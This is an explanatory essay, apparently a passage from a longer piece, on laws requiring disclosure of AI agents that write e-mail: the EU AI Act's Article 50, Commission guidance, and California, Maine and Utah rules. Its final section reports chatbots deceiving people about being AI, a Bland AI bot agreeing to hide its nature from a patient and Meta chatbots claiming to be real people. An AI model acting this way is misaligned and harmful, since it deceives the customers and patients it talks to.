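Companies, employees and survey workers often gain by hiding their use of AI agents, so many agents will go unlabeled if labeling is voluntary. Some governments now require disclosure. The broadest rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Several US states have narrower rules.

### What Article 50 requires

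The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the account manager's employer buys a mail agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

Article 50 contains four duties:

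| What the AI does | Who owes the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Interacts directly with people | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI |
| Generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark the output so that software can recognize it |
| Recognizes emotions or sorts people by biometric traits | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it |
| Produces deepfakes, or public-interest text that nobody has reviewed | Deployer | Label the content |

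An agent that answers e-mail interacts directly with people, so its provider has the main duty to make sure they know it is AI. The employer that deploys the agent doesn't have this duty, although it decides whose name appears under the messages. Deployers have a separate duty to label text, but it covers only published text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) don't count private correspondence, even when it is professional, or internal company messages as published.

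A company is also a provider if it builds an agent in-house, or modifies another company's system, and uses it under its own name. Providers outside the EU have the duty too if people use their system's output in the EU, but use they could not have foreseen does not count.

Authorities can fine a company that breaks Article 50 up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A small company with a turnover of €10 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €300,000.

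The marking duty might eventually help investigators, since it requires marks that software can detect. Providers of systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to comply. But ordinary readers can't see a hidden mark, so it can't replace the notice that an interactive system must give. It is also hard to hide a mark in the wording of a reply as short as "Thursday is fine."

### What an e-mail agent has to disclose

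The guidelines explain how the European Commission interprets Article 50, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. In July the Commission approved the text as a draft and postponed formal adoption until all language versions were ready (European Commission, 2026). The official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The Commission last updated the page on November 5, but the page doesn't give the date of formal adoption.

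The July text covers agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or manage correspondence. The European Commission expects an agent to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. An agent in the account manager's mailbox would have to identify itself as AI and name either the account manager or her employer. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

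One of the Commission's examples is an e-mail with an AI label at the top. One clear notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but each new person needs one, so a buyer who joins an old e-mail thread should get a notice even if the others already know. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough by itself, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests someone is confused. The podcast guest's agent told Dial that AI was "working behind the scenes", which might have been too vague because those words could also describe a person using a writing tool.

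People don't need to disclose AI help with messages they have properly reviewed and sent themselves. When an agent and a person share a conversation, the duty to disclose covers only the agent's unreviewed messages. Being able to step in doesn't count as review. An employee who approves 300 replies an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read the customer's message and check the answer. But outsiders can't see how long she spent, so a company could claim that staff reviewed messages when they had only clicked "send".

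The European Commission also suggests that digital identity wallets could hold proof of an agent's identity and of what its user has authorized it to do. A buyer could use this proof to confirm that the account manager had given permission, which a signature from the agent's maker can't show.

### When AI use is obvious

A provider does not have to give notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The European Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases that leave "almost no doubt". People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognize one when it writes to them.

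A coding assistant available only to professional developers can qualify for the exception, as can an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. An agent that writes from a colleague's account under her name doesn't qualify, because recipients have every reason to think she wrote the message. A customer-service chatbot that people might mistake for a person doesn't qualify either. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorizes for criminal investigations, such as an AI undercover agent.

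### State laws in the United States

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, applies to the person who uses a bot. To prove a violation, someone would have to show that:

- a person was responsible for almost none of the account's actions or posts
- the user intended to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity
- the user did so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message
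- the aim was to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

Under California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, a person who uses a bot is protected from liability if they disclose it. Lawyers generally read the Act's provision on sales as covering customer-service bots, according to Sampson and Van Eecke in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*.

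California's law seems poorly suited to an agent that takes over an existing mailbox. If the agent writes 60 percent of the messages and the account manager writes the rest, the account probably isn't a bot under the law. Even if the agent writes everything, the prices and delivery dates it gives may be true, which would make deception about the content hard to prove. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 17940* (2024) also defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, which may exclude private e-mail.

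The bill AB 410 would have removed the requirement to prove intent. It would have required a bot to identify itself in its first message, answer truthfully when asked and not mislead people about what it was. But the bill covered only bots that communicated autonomously, and it kept the test of whether substantially all of an account's actions or posts were made by something other than a person, so an account shared by a person and an agent might still not have been covered.

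The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that requiring all bots, not just deceptive ones, to disclose that they are bots would violate the constitutional right to free speech. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) calls this debatable. It argues that an autonomous AI system's words are less closely connected to any person's speech, and notes that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements.

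The State Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, and Microsoft supported it. In August the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill, which stopped it from reaching a vote of the full Senate. The committee's staff had warned of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) lists no later action, and the 2025–2026 session has ended.

Maine has a broader consumer rule that doesn't require intent. The Maine Legislature (2025) barred businesses from using a chatbot or other computer technology in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human, unless the business gives clear and conspicuous notice. The rule depends on what the consumer might believe, so it doesn't matter how much of an account's mail is automated.

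In ordinary sales, the Utah Code's *Required disclosures* (2025) requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI only if a consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI. "Am I talking to a human?" would count, but "Are you there?" probably wouldn't. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that people in regulated occupations must disclose AI prominently, without being asked, in higher-risk interactions such as those involving financial or legal services. A business that identifies its AI at the start of an interaction and throughout it can avoid penalties for failing to answer a consumer's question.

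Utah's approach lets customers check whether they are dealing with AI simply by asking, but they have to suspect it first. A buyer who has dealt with the same account manager for eight years is unlikely to ask whether the manager is human.

### Who must disclose in four situations

The table applies these laws to four kinds of takeover. It assumes that nobody reviews the agent's messages and that a person reads them.

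| Situation | EU AI Act | California, Maine and Utah |
|---|---|---|
| A company's agent writes under a former employee's name | The agent's provider, which may be the company | The company, mainly when it deals with consumers |
| An employee's agent answers colleagues | The agent's provider | Probably nobody |
| A private person's agent writes to a bank | The agent's provider | Probably nobody |
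| A thief's agent writes from a stolen mailbox | The agent's provider, which may be the thief | The thief, in some cases |

If a company builds an AI agent that uses a former employee's name, it must make the agent disclose that it is AI and is acting for the company. If the company bought the agent, the software company has that duty. The law is less clear if the buyer then turns off the disclosure. A company that modifies a system and puts it into use under its own name becomes a provider, but changing a setting may not count as modifying the system.

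Maine's law would require the company to notify consumers, and Utah's would require it to answer those who asked. The buyers at a manufacturer are probably not consumers, so neither law is likely to help them. None of these AI laws would apply if a human colleague wrote under the former employee's name.

Under Article 50, the provider must design the agent to identify itself to people, including colleagues. Neither an employee who uses a purchased agent nor her employer owes that duty, but an employee who writes her own agent might count as its provider. The state laws described here concern sales, elections or consumers, so an employer that wants disclosure between colleagues will need its own policy.

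The AI Act exempts customers from deployers' duties when they use an AI agent to write to a bank for purely personal purposes, but it doesn't exempt the agent's provider. The European Commission specifically applies the notice requirement to agents that contact someone who represents an organization, such as a bank employee. No notice is necessary if the message is meant only for the bank's software. Maine's and Utah's laws protect consumers from businesses, not the reverse. Computer-access law separately determines whether the agent may log in to the customer's account.

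A commercial AI agent should identify itself even when a thief uses it to send email from a stolen mailbox, but the thief can look for an agent that doesn't or build one from free components. Building one could make the thief a provider with a duty to disclose, though someone already committing fraud is unlikely to care. The thief's intent to deceive fits California's law, but the law's definition of a bot may not cover a mailbox in which the real owner wrote thousands of messages.

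Because the EU regulates providers, one company's design decision can affect every user of its agent, including private individuals, whom the state laws mostly don't cover. The disadvantage is that the person who most wants to hide the agent often isn't the one required to disclose it. State laws apply directly to that person, but in fewer situations.

### Why a company would keep the human name

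A company that gives an AI agent a former account manager's name keeps the trust she built and avoids the loss of trust that disclosing AI use tends to cause.

A human name may also make customers feel more attached to the service. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites research suggesting that even basic chatbots can create emotional connections that benefit businesses. It adds that designers build bots to increase engagement, which can work against disclosing what they are. The committee also argues that "transparency fosters trust", but this conflicts with the experiments in which disclosure reduced trust.

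Suppose a supplier earns $2 million a year in profit from long-standing customers. An AI label leads them to ask for a second quote on a fifth of their orders, and the supplier loses a quarter of those orders. If all orders are equally profitable, the label costs the supplier 5 percent of that profit, or $100,000 a year. The supplier might avoid this loss by keeping the old name, while also saving on wages.

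The supplier could keep some of the benefit without deceiving customers. A named agent that clearly identifies itself as AI can still give customers a familiar contact, as "Amelia AI" does at SaaStr. Or an employee could take over the account, introduce herself and properly review the agent's drafts. With either option, the supplier would lose some of the trust customers had in the old account manager.

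### Whether the laws bind only honest companies

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepts that bad actors probably won't identify their bots, so critics can argue that disclosure laws mainly bind people with the least to hide. The committee hopes that labels on other bots will teach consumers how common bots are and make them more careful.

Labels could also make people less careful about unlabelled messages, which they may wrongly assume are safer. Suppose agents write 100 of every 1,000 messages a company receives, and five of those 100 are fraudulent. After a new law takes effect, 80 of the honest messages from agents carry labels. Agents wrote only 20 of the 920 unlabelled messages, or about 2 percent instead of 10, but those 20 include all five fraudulent ones. The share of unlabelled messages that are fraudulent therefore rises slightly, from 0.50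 to 0.54 percent.

One argument for these laws is that a common rule makes it easier for honest companies to disclose their use of AI. Without one, a supplier that labels its agent may lose orders to a competitor that doesn't. Requiring both to use labels removes that advantage. Microsoft's support for AB 410 is consistent with this, since a company that already labels its bots loses little when its competitors have to do the same.

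The laws also make concealment punishable. If a company gains $G$ by hiding an agent and expects a penalty of $F$ if caught, hiding it pays only while the probability of being caught is below

$$p=\frac{G}{F}$$

For the supplier, $G$ is $100,000. In California, the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under a broader consumer protection law, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. If the supplier sent 1,000 messages and each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million, and hiding the agent would pay only if the chance of being caught was below 4 percent. At AB 410's $1,000 per violation, the threshold would be 10 percent. Courts could impose much less, and California's law may not cover the supplier's e-mails. In the EU, the agent's provider would pay the fine, so it might not deter a supplier that had bought the agent.

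The argument about punishment is strongest for companies, because many people may know about the agent. Technicians set it up, managers approve it, and the former account manager may hear from a customer who thinks she still works there. Under the AI Act, anyone affected can complain to the authorities, who then don't have to rely on a detector. An employee who secretly uses an agent may leave no witnesses. A thief has something to hide, but already risks punishment for much more serious offences.

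### Enforcement and compliance so far

The EU's disclosure duties and the powers to enforce them both took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). As of early December, it is too early to judge how strictly authorities will use these powers. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises agents whose makers also built the underlying model.

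California has had much longer to enforce its 2018 law, but there appears to be no published case of the state doing so. The Association of Business Trial Lawyers (2019) noted that the law doesn't specify who can enforce it or what penalties apply. Perkins Coie concluded that private individuals could not sue under it. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (November 2025) reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's newer AI laws.

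Good measurements of compliance are also scarce. In Twilio's survey, far more brands than consumers said that AI agents identify themselves, but the survey recorded opinions and didn't check what the agents did. WIRED tested several bots in 2024, before most of these laws applied. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a customer-service bot from Bland AI agreed to hide from a patient that it was AI. A Senate analysis reproduced by CalMatters adds that OpenAI's voice bot consistently denied being human, while Meta's chatbots carried an AI label but claimed in conversation to be real people.

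Meta's bots would have passed a check for AI labels but failed a test that asked them directly whether they were AI. Regulators could easily run both tests on a public chatbot. An agent in an account manager's mailbox is harder to test because regulators would first need a reason to write to the account manager.
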